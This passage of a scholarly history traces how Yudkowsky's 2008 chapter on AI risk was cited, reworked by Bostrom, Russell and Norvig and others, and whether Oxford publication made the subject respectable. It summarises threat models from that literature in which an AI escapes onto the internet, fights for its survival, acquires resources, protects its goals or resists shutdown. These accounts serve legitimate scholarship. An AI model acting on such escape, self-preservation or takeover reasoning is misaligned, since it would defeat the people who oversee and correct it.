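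Russell and Norvig depart further from Yudkowsky's chapter in the next sentence, where they conclude that the challenge is "mechanism design", and that AI systems should evolve "under a system of checks and balances". In economics, mechanism design means choosing rules so that self-interested players still produce a good result. For example, if the highest bidder in an auction wins but pays only the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding less than they think the object is worth. This works only if no player is strong enough to ignore the rules. Yudkowsky was planning for a first AI that might overpower everyone else, and he wanted to give it good motives because he did not expect outside restraints to hold. Russell and Norvig may have been stating their own view, and it is a reasonable one, but most students would have taken it for a summary of the chapter.

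They also offer an example that improves on one of Yudkowsky's. If people had built an extremely powerful AI in 1800 and given it the morals of the time, they write, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery and to take the vote away from women. Yudkowsky's imaginary AI from before the telescope could learn from observing the planets that its programmers were wrong about the Sun. No such observation would correct a machine that approved of slavery, because its mistake would be in its values rather than its beliefs about the world.

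Russell and Norvig also don't think it would be safe simply to let the machine revise its morals. It might read that people think it is acceptable to kill annoying insects, partly because insects have such primitive brains, and conclude that it may kill humans, whose brains are primitive compared with its own. So a fixed goal may preserve the errors of its time, but letting the goal change may lead to something much worse. Yudkowsky's distinction between values and factual beliefs helps with errors of fact but does not solve this problem.

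The textbook's version spread further through Wikipedia. In January 2013 the article *Friendly artificial intelligence* credited Yudkowsky with the term but described the idea, his best known, by quoting Russell and Norvig's paragraph, including the part about checks and balances.

### Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers (2010) discussed the intelligence explosion at length in *The Singularity*, published in an academic philosophy journal. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, lists his article first among the works that cite *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). But when Chalmers explains what people mean by "singularity", he credits a different text by Yudkowsky, from 2007, which distinguishes three schools of thought. The "accelerating change" school, which Chalmers associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects technology to keep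 speeding up. The "event horizon" school, which he associates with Vinge, holds that nobody can foresee what happens once minds smarter than ours exist. The third school expects an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers owes a debt to Yudkowsky, but not to the chapter. An index entry shows that one work cites another but not what it took from it, and Chalmers could have found the central argument in Good's 1965 paper.

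Bostrom edited the chapter, so his later work is weak evidence of the chapter's influence on scholars who had no connection to it, but that work does show which parts he thought worth keeping. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) cites the chapter once, for its passage about the giant insects on old magazine covers. Bostrom quotes the passage at length to illustrate how people expect human passions in things that have no reason to have them.

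Bostrom then argues that an AI's motives could be even less like ours than an alien's. An alien would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its offspring, but an AI need not care about any of these. Somebody could build one whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on a particular island, and Bostrom thinks this would be easier than building one with human values. The citation is substantive because he adopts Yudkowsky's diagnosis and builds on it.

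Several other points in Bostrom's paper are close to the chapter, but he doesn't cite it for them. He imagines all human minds as a tight cluster in a much larger space of possible minds, with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as near neighbours. He argues that an agent has a reason to protect its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. This resembles Yudkowsky's refusal to take a pill that would make him enjoy murder. Bostrom also observes in a footnote that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources", which is similar to the chapter's point that an AI could find other uses for their atoms.

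Bostrom credits Omohundro, not Yudkowsky, with the idea behind his instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same things as means to those goals, such as continued existence, better technology and more resources. He suggests that even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might never stop acquiring resources, because it could always use more of them to check that it had made 32. The thesis explains why an AI with almost any goal might want to use our atoms, which Yudkowsky's famous sentence about them does not. A scholar who needed that argument would therefore have good reason to cite Bostrom's version.

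Bostrom used more of the chapter in *Superintelligence* two years later. He quoted Yudkowsky on the village idiot and Einstein to explain why a rise in machine intelligence might look more sudden than it was. He set out the chapter's scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories and builds its own molecular machinery. The giant insect also appeared again. The book sold well, so it must have introduced these passages to many people who had not read *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

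### Later classifications of AI risk

By the late 2010s there was enough writing on AI risk for people to begin sorting it. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, mention several earlier attempts. In 2003 Yudkowsky drew up a table of ways a Friendly AI could fail, and in 2015 Yampolskiy sorted the causes of dangerous AI by whether they were internal or external and whether they arose before or after the system came into use. Sotala and Yampolskiy classified proposals for making AI safe. In 2017 Barrett and Baum suggested that analysts use fault trees, diagrams that start from a disaster and trace back through the failures that could combine to cause it.

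Baum, who wrote that paper with Barrett, had earlier reviewed the book in *Risk Analysis* and said how hard it would be to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The paper cites Yudkowsky's chapter, which gave no such estimate, and uses a fault tree to fill that gap. A fault tree replaces one very difficult estimate with several smaller ones, so people who disagree about the total can at least find out which part they disagree about.

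Turchin and Denkenberger use the chapter more heavily. They call it and *Superintelligence* "canonical", and compare every other scenario with the timeline they take from these two works. In that timeline, AI improves steadily until one system can improve itself. That system then surpasses the others by many orders of magnitude and becomes a "singleton", a single power that governs the world. They cite Yudkowsky for a "hard takeoff" lasting days or weeks, and for a stage at which the AI has escaped onto the internet but cannot yet take over the Earth. They add a stage of their own, "young AI", when a machine is slightly more capable than people and has to fight for its survival.

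Turchin and Denkenberger take their dates from a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, giving 2061 as the year by which the respondents thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. The survey supplied something Baum had found missing from the 2008 book, where he called methods for collecting expert opinion the most glaring omission among the methods covered. But the survey was about when AI would reach the human level. Turchin and Denkenberger adopt Yudkowsky and Bostrom's account of what happens next as a baseline, without testing it. That is reasonable when the aim is to draw up a classification, but it means that their paper adds no new evidence for a sudden takeoff.

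Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort risks by who is responsible and whether they intended harm. They mention the chapter once, in a list of five works that have examined existential risk from superintelligent machines. The work listed directly before it is Hibbard's 2001 article, which Yudkowsky had attacked. They credit the chapter to "Yudkowsky et al.", although he wrote it alone.

Russell co-wrote the textbook that devoted a paragraph to Yudkowsky in 2009, but in 2023 Critch and Russell cited him only in passing. They credited the main ideas to older writers, naming the mathematician Norbert Wiener for the problem of giving a machine the purpose people really want and I. J. Good for the danger of rapid self-improvement.

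They also discuss a danger that does not fit the chapter's picture of a single decisive machine. They write that most research on such risks had concentrated on one misaligned AI. In one of their stories, companies automate their management and then nearly all their other jobs, because those that keep human workers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. By then people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. No first mover seizes power in this story, so nobody could have prevented the outcome just by making the first powerful AI Friendly.

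### Counting citations

PhilPapers listed 35 citations for *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in February 2025. Besides Chalmers, the list includes Fabio Fossa's 2018 article on artificial moral agents in *Ethics and Information Technology* and Wolfhart Totschnig's 2020 article on fully autonomous AI in *Science and Engineering Ethics*.

This count covers only philosophy and neighbouring subjects. Indexes differ in which publications they cover, and much of the work on AI risk has appeared in computing papers, institute reports and books. An index that searches the web for anything that looks scholarly will usually find far more citations than one limited to selected journals.

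Citations to book chapters are also hard to count because some indexes credit them to the chapter and others to the whole book. Yudkowsky's text also circulated as a 2006 draft with a shorter title and as a copy on his website dated 2007, so an index may split its citations among several records. He had two chapters in the same book, and either can appear as "Yudkowsky 2008". A mistake in a reference, such as the extra authors Critch and Russell listed, can prevent a computer from matching the reference to the right record.

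The citation count also gives equal weight to very different uses. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the chapter six times in their first few pages and take most of a timeline from it, while Critch and Russell name it once in a list, yet each paper adds one to the count. The count includes mistaken citations too. One of Turchin and Denkenberger's six appears to be a mistake, since they describe how Yampolskiy studied past failures of AI systems but cite Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

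For the same reasons, 35 is a poor figure to compare with the citation counts for other chapters in the book. Political scientists are the most likely readers of the chapter on nuclear war, and a philosophy index covers little of what they write. Yudkowsky's chapter on biases reviews experiments that are relevant to any large risk. If it had more citations than the AI chapter, that would probably be because more people had a use for it, not because they found it more convincing.

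### Citations from allies

Six of the citing works described above appeared before 2015. Four of them have at least one author with ties to the Singularity Institute or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom, who directed the Oxford institute, wrote two of the four. Muehlhauser and Helm worked for the Singularity Institute, and Joshua Fox, Yampolskiy's co-author, was a research associate there. The other two works are Russell and Norvig's textbook and Chalmers's article, which grew out of a talk he gave in 2009 at the Singularity Institute's conference, the Singularity Summit.

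The share in this small group is therefore two-thirds, but it would be wrong to apply that figure to all early citations. The group consists of well-known works rather than a random sample, and people who write about AI risk tend to remember works by the topic's best-known advocates. The share among obscure papers could be higher or lower.

The ties also matter more for passing citations than for citations that come with an argument. When Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a machine may learn the wrong ethical rule, anyone can check their reasoning, and its quality doesn't depend on their having been Yudkowsky's colleagues. A passing citation from a colleague may show only that the two knew each other's work.

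### Which ideas travelled

Later scholars adopted the name "Friendly AI" more widely than anything else in the chapter. Baum, Russell and Norvig, and Yampolskiy and Fox all used it, although Yudkowsky had coined it years before the chapter. It did not last as the usual name for the subject. Turchin and Denkenberger mostly write about "AI alignment" instead, as do Critch and Russell.

Other ideas changed as people passed them on.

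| Idea | In the chapter | In a later work |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | An AI with motives that are reliably good for people | An AI with "a desire not to harm humans" (Russell and Norvig) |
| Human atoms | An AI that can already rearrange matter on a vast scale finds another use for them | An AI uses them while it is still hiding on the internet (Turchin and Denkenberger) |
| Smiling faces | A machine learns from examples what a smile is, and its rule also fits tiny pictures | A machine "told to maximize happiness" covers the universe with smiley faces (Turchin and Denkenberger) |

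The later versions are shorter and easier to remember, but each leaves out part of the original point. An AI that only avoided harming people might let them die of diseases it could cure. An AI that began taking people apart for their atoms before it was strong enough to win would reveal that it was a threat. The change to the smiling faces example matters most for anyone trying to prevent the disaster. If the machine has misread an instruction, its makers might hope to solve the problem with a clearer one. Yudkowsky's machine was given no instruction, so clearer wording would not have helped.

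None of the works described here cites the chapter for the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, Yudkowsky's name for inferring what an AI would do from what it could do. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes a related point and is easier to use in an argument, because it is a general claim about intelligence and goals rather than the name of a mistake. The works don't cite the chapter's analogy with Fermi's reactor either. Russell and Norvig quote Good on the intelligence explosion, and Critch and Russell also cite him on it.

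The distinction between technical and philosophical failure was no more widely adopted. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss "philosophical" problems, but they mean problems that an advanced AI might run into late in its own development and that might stop it working, whereas Yudkowsky meant a mistake by the people who build an AI.

These citations also omit his division of strategies into local, majoritarian and unanimous. This omission is more surprising, because the division applies to almost any proposal for dealing with AI and does not depend on a fast takeoff. One likely reason is that most of these writers were asking what a powerful machine would do or how to design a safe one. The division is useful mainly to people deciding which companies or governments would have to cooperate, and few of the scholars citing the chapter were working on that question.

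## Whether publication by Oxford made AI risk respectable

A subject can become academically respectable when a university press publishes a book on it, when experts check the text, or when academics already trust the editors and other contributors. Respectability can also come when researchers with no previous stake take the subject up, or when universities or donors fund work on it. These do not always happen together. In 2008 Yudkowsky's chapter clearly had a reputable publisher and distinguished editors and fellow contributors. It is much less clear that AI experts had reviewed it, and most of the independent interest and funding came years later.

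### Why AI researchers avoided the subject

Near the start of his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky explained that he cited little earlier work on the risks of AI because, as far as he could tell, there were no major works to cite as of January 2006. He had searched the literature and found mostly short, non-technical papers whose only major common source was Isaac Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics", from a 1942 short story.

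He blamed the history of the field. AI researchers had promised human-level machines and failed in public. He wrote that this left them with a taboo against talking about human-level abilities, and a stronger one against anyone who seemed to claim an ability without a working program to demonstrate it. In his experience, they assumed that anyone working on Friendly AI was implicitly claiming to have a design powerful enough to need it. He admitted that he was speculating from personal conversations.

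The version in Bostrom and Ćirković's book omits the remark about major works and the passage on the taboo but keeps a historical example. In 1955 four scientists proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and their proposal contains the first recorded use of the phrase "artificial intelligence". They wanted ten men to spend two months on topics including language, creativity and self-improvement, and expected a significant advance. They did not mention safety, not even to dismiss it. Yudkowsky points out that a machine would need to be Friendly well before it had all the abilities they listed.

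Yudkowsky mentions two partial exceptions to this neglect. The 2003 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook had a section on the ethics and risks of AI, which mentioned the intelligence explosion and called for more research soon. In 2006 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* ran a special issue on machine ethics, though its articles mostly dealt with near-term systems for particular jobs. One article called it a safe bet that the disasters in the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films would not happen by the dates depicted.

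The textbook is important because two leading AI researchers wrote it and it raised the subject five years before Oxford University Press did. The danger had therefore already gained a little acceptance in AI research, independently of the 2008 book.

Yudkowsky's account of the taboo rests on anecdotes, but people can test one of its implications. If researchers distrusted talk about powerful machines because nobody had built one, a respected publisher could do little to change their minds, but working machines could do a lot.

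### Who checked the chapter

The printed chapter thanks ten people for comments and criticisms, including Robin Hanson, who wrote another of the book's chapters; the AI researcher Ben Goertzel; and Hibbard, whose proposal the chapter attacks. It also thanks Peter McCluskey, its most enthusiastic reviewer, who had therefore helped with the text before he called it probably the most important chapter in the book. The 2006 draft also thanks the book's editors, Bostrom and Ćirković, which shows that both had commented on it.

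Some of these people were qualified to judge the arguments, but only the editors had any power over what was printed. When Hibbard objected to the draft, Yudkowsky kept the passage about him and added a footnote. A journal referee could have made the same objection to an editor, who might have demanded a rewrite.

The best evidence that an outsider read the book before publication is in its acknowledgements, where Bostrom and Ćirković thank Cosma Shalizi, whom they call a "physicist and polymath", for a "close, erudite and immensely helpful critical reading" of an entire draft. Shalizi was trained as a scientist and did not belong to Yudkowsky's institute. But he was one person reading 22 chapters on subjects from supernovae to totalitarianism, and the editors do not say what he thought of the AI chapter or whether his comments led to changes in it.

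The editors also thank three members of staff at Oxford University Press for their interest in the project, but they do not mention any referees. The press normally asks outside academics to assess a proposal, and a committee of Oxford academics approves its books, so somebody independent probably judged the volume worth publishing. That judgement would cover the whole book and its editors, and would not require an AI specialist to check Chapter 15 in detail.

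The term "peer-reviewed" is ambiguous in the *Nature* review quoted on Bostrom and Ćirković's website. It may mean that experts had read the chapters, or that the chapters report findings from refereed journals. The second meaning fits Napier's chapter on asteroids, which could draw on decades of published measurements, but it fits Yudkowsky's chapter poorly. He cites refereed work on evolution and psychology, but his main claims about AI are his own.

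The chapter's reference list includes two articles from the machine ethics issue twice each. The duplicates do not affect any argument, but they also suggest that nobody checked the final text very closely.

### What the Oxford name could do

Yudkowsky's chapter comes directly before one by Frank Wilczek, who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2004. Wilczek writes in his chapter that the most urgent and realistic catastrophes would come from nuclear weapons and climate change, and he was not vouching for Yudkowsky. Rees was just as guarded about AI in his foreword. A reader who saw only the names on the contents page could easily have thought the other contributors supported the AI chapter more than they did.

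Publication by Oxford gave the institute a modest but useful benefit. Its supporters, who before 2008 could direct newcomers only to web pages and mailing lists, could now cite a book from Oxford University Press. The institute also kept a free copy of the chapter on its website, but not every reader noticed where the chapter had been published. In one online discussion, a commenter had to point out that the file seemed to come from an Oxford book.

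Publication by Oxford did not remove the embarrassment of talking about AI risk. Brian Tomasik, who discovered Yudkowsky's work in 2006 and became a computer science student the next year, describes his own embarrassment in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). He took the Singularity Institute's ideas more seriously than Ray Kurzweil's, but he disliked mentioning the institute because the word "Singularity" set off "insanity alarms" in listeners. He says the ideas seemed less crazy to him as he learned cognitive science and came to see the brain as a kind of computer with simple parts, which made the difference between ordinary programs and human minds look like one of degree.

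A blog post from GiveWell (2010), an organisation that assesses charities for donors, shows that many people still dismissed discussion of AI risk almost two years after the book came out. The author thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and wrote that "it's a shame that many laugh off such discussion". The author planned to attend the institute's annual conference, but did not consider it a strong opportunity for donors.

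In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, defended the institute by quoting Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI. According to Tallinn, Looks told a conference in Oxford that developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". An AI developer's endorsement is better evidence about the arguments than a publisher's name, but this was one developer's opinion, chosen by a supporter of the institute.

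### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and poorly argued, and that its work might make a catastrophe more likely. He also questioned whether it had the right structure and staff. He rejected the argument, sometimes made by supporters, that the stakes were so high that even a small chance of the institute being right justified a donation. He noted that the institute's own representatives wanted support only if its arguments were strong and it worked effectively.

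One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the possibility that "tool" AI would be much safer. A tool AI works out an answer and shows it to people instead of acting on it. Yudkowsky's chapter does little to answer this because it is mostly about machines that pursue their own aims. Later events weakened the objection. By 2026 companies were selling language models as agents that carried out long tasks on their own, because customers wanted the work done rather than just instructions for doing it.

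Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft before Karnofsky posted it. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered "in clear argumentative writing". This admission came four years after the institute's best-known researcher had published a chapter with Oxford. Critics could cite the chapter, but it did not contain a full case that they could assess. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser added that the institute was making comprehensive changes.

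The institute's publishing habits were still informal a year later. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he urgently had to write up some unsolved problems in Friendly AI, and that he might post the first draft on Facebook. Academics also circulate drafts to get quick comments, but a professor deciding whether to take a field seriously usually looks for finished papers in journals, and the institute had produced few.

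Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a general pattern in which researchers who feared an AI catastrophe built their own intellectual world. This spared them some of academia's burdens and perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths. One strength they gave up was the obligation to persuade strangers. An editor who already shared an author's interests could not impose that obligation, whichever press published the work.

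### Other reasons the subject gained standing

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, credit the 2008 book with bringing the term "global catastrophic risk" to prominence. In a large open database, they found that the number of works mentioning either global catastrophic or existential risk rose from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, an average increase of about 23% a year. Some of these works mention the terms only in passing. The low figure for 2010 rules out a sudden rush of scholars into the field, but not a delayed effect, because academic papers take a year or two to appear.

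Phoenix and Treder's chapter on nanotechnology appeared in the same book as Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. When Jehn and colleagues sorted the literature into ten groups according to shared references, AI formed one of the largest, while nanotechnology did not form a group. If publication by Oxford had been enough to establish a subject, it should have established both. The comparison is only suggestive, because nuclear war did not form a group either, though it is clearly a respectable subject whose specialists mostly write for one another using different terms.

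The comparison with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014, is more telling. In a note added in February 2015, Tomasik wrote that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and many others had begun to discuss AI risk after the book, and that almost every major news outlet had run at least one or two articles about it. This publicity came far sooner than he had expected. Oxford had published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with its chapter on AI risk and Bostrom as an editor, six years earlier without any similar response.

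*Superintelligence* was a whole book by one Oxford academic, and famous people recommended it. By the time it appeared, neural networks had also begun to succeed at tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, so powerful AI seemed less remote. The 2008 chapter may still have helped indirectly, since Bostrom reused several of its examples. If so, Yudkowsky's ideas gained more from Bostrom's book than from their original publication by Oxford.

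Two other events are harder to separate from these. In 2012 Rees co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price. This established the subject at a second leading university and committed Rees to it far more than a foreword had. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) appeared in June 2014 as a 19-page chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, where people interested in AI were more likely to find Yudkowsky's work than in a book on disasters. But it appeared at almost the same time as *Superintelligence*, so nobody could tell which of the two had persuaded a reader in 2015.

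The change that mattered most to AI researchers was probably technical. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned their worries into a research agenda. It set out five problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects
- preventing a system from getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of its task
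- supervising systems when people cannot check everything they do
- letting a system explore without causing damage
- keeping it reliable when conditions differ from those in training.

The second problem resembles Yudkowsky's machine that fills the galaxy with tiny smiles, and the last resembles the story of the army's tanks. Engineers could study both problems on existing programs, so they could work on safety without claiming that their own machines were close to human intelligence, a claim Yudkowsky thought the taboo forbade. When ChatGPT succeeded a few years later, the public could also see the kind of working program the field had lacked in 2006.

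Other risks have gained acceptance in a similar way. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe how Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed in 1980 that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Many scientists still doubted in the late 1980s that mass extinctions had really happened, but the discovery of a huge crater in Mexico around 1990 helped convince them. Carl Sagan and four colleagues published their calculations about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, in *Science*. In both cases, other scientists could examine physical evidence or a model.

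A famous name can still attract attention without such evidence. In 2003 Rees put the chance that civilisation would survive the century at about 50%. Beard and Torres think the estimate had little scientific value, but say it drew scholars and the public to the subject.

### A small network and its critics

Several recent histories argue that much of this standing came from a small group of people who supported one another. Beard and Torres date the academic study of existential risk to a 2002 paper by Bostrom and say the field grew out of transhumanism. If one expects technology to create vast numbers of happier and more capable beings, anything that might prevent this looks like an enormous loss. They place the 2008 book in the field's first period. Its chapters mostly study each disaster through its cause, to find ways to interrupt the chain of events. The book therefore treated AI in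 the same format as asteroids and volcanoes, although the evidence about AI was very different.

In their account, the field grew mainly after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do as much good as possible. Cremer and Kemp write in *Democratising Risk* that philanthropists gave hundreds of millions of dollars to institutions working on existential risk, although the field was still relatively small. Jehn and colleagues found that a small group of authors had written many of the field's articles.

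In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community creates and spreads its ideas by examining its career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A summary from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, says that members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a continuing voice in debates about AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues noted a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group's outsized influence on policy. It recommends that researchers publish enough of their methods and materials for outsiders to check and challenge their claims.

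Several signs of approval for Yudkowsky's chapter came from Bostrom or his institute, so counting them separately would count one person's opinion several times. Bostrom knew Yudkowsky's online community, edited the chapter and commented on a draft. His institute then recommended it in a reading list, and he later cited it, reused its examples and wrote another chapter with Yudkowsky.

Expert endorsements are stronger evidence when they are independent. Suppose an expert would endorse a good argument 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, and a reader initially thinks an argument is equally likely to be good or bad. One endorsement raises the chance that it is good to 67%, and four independent endorsements raise it to 94%. But if the other three experts always agree with the first, their endorsements add nothing, and the chance remains 67%.

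Standing that comes from a university's name can also be lost. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to an Extropian mailing list in 1996. The political scientist Daniel Drezner quotes an account by Torres, a former supporter of the movement who became one of its leading critics, who understood that the email was "the last straw" for Oxford's philosophy department. This account is second-hand, and the department had already been in dispute with the institute for years. Oxford closed the institute in 2024, but this did not change the merits of the arguments about AI.

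Some critics go much further. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, writes that a "veneer of scientific rigor" in studies of existential risk gives the technology industry often undeserved respectability. He points out that leading AI companies warn about the dangers of general AI and then suggest that only companies like themselves should be allowed to build it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on work by Gebru and Torres that connects the movement to the eugenics tradition through transhumanism and several related philosophies. It also objects that AI companies wrote their safety frameworks internally, without consulting the communities their products affect.

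These criticisms raise serious questions about who decides which risks matter, but they do not show that the feared catastrophe is unlikely. Whether a machine will keep its training goals in a new situation does not depend on the politics of the person who first raised the question. Grba also treats general AI largely as science fiction, a view that is hard to maintain now that language models do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Grba says there is no reason to believe that software could adopt domination as a goal without human input, but overlooks Yudkowsky's argument that a machine could be dangerous without having domination as a goal, because it had another use for the resources people need.

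Another reply is that nearly every new field starts with a few enthusiasts who read and cite one another because nobody else is interested yet. The test is whether outsiders later join for their own reasons. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed peer-reviewed research and found that it addressed a wide range of risks throughout the life of AI systems, which challenges the common idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. This shows that safety research is well established in academic computing. The review gives less support to Yudkowsky's particular fears, because a researcher who makes an image classifier more reliable need not believe that AI could kill everyone.

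The network has also been more open to criticism than its critics' descriptions might suggest. According to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page, Karnofsky's attack became the most popular article ever on LessWrong, the forum where many of the institute's supporters gathered. Beard and Kemp both worked at the Cambridge centre that Rees and Tallinn had founded, and Kemp also co-wrote the survey by Jehn and colleagues. So some of the best evidence that a few people dominated the field comes from researchers who worked at the field's own institutions.
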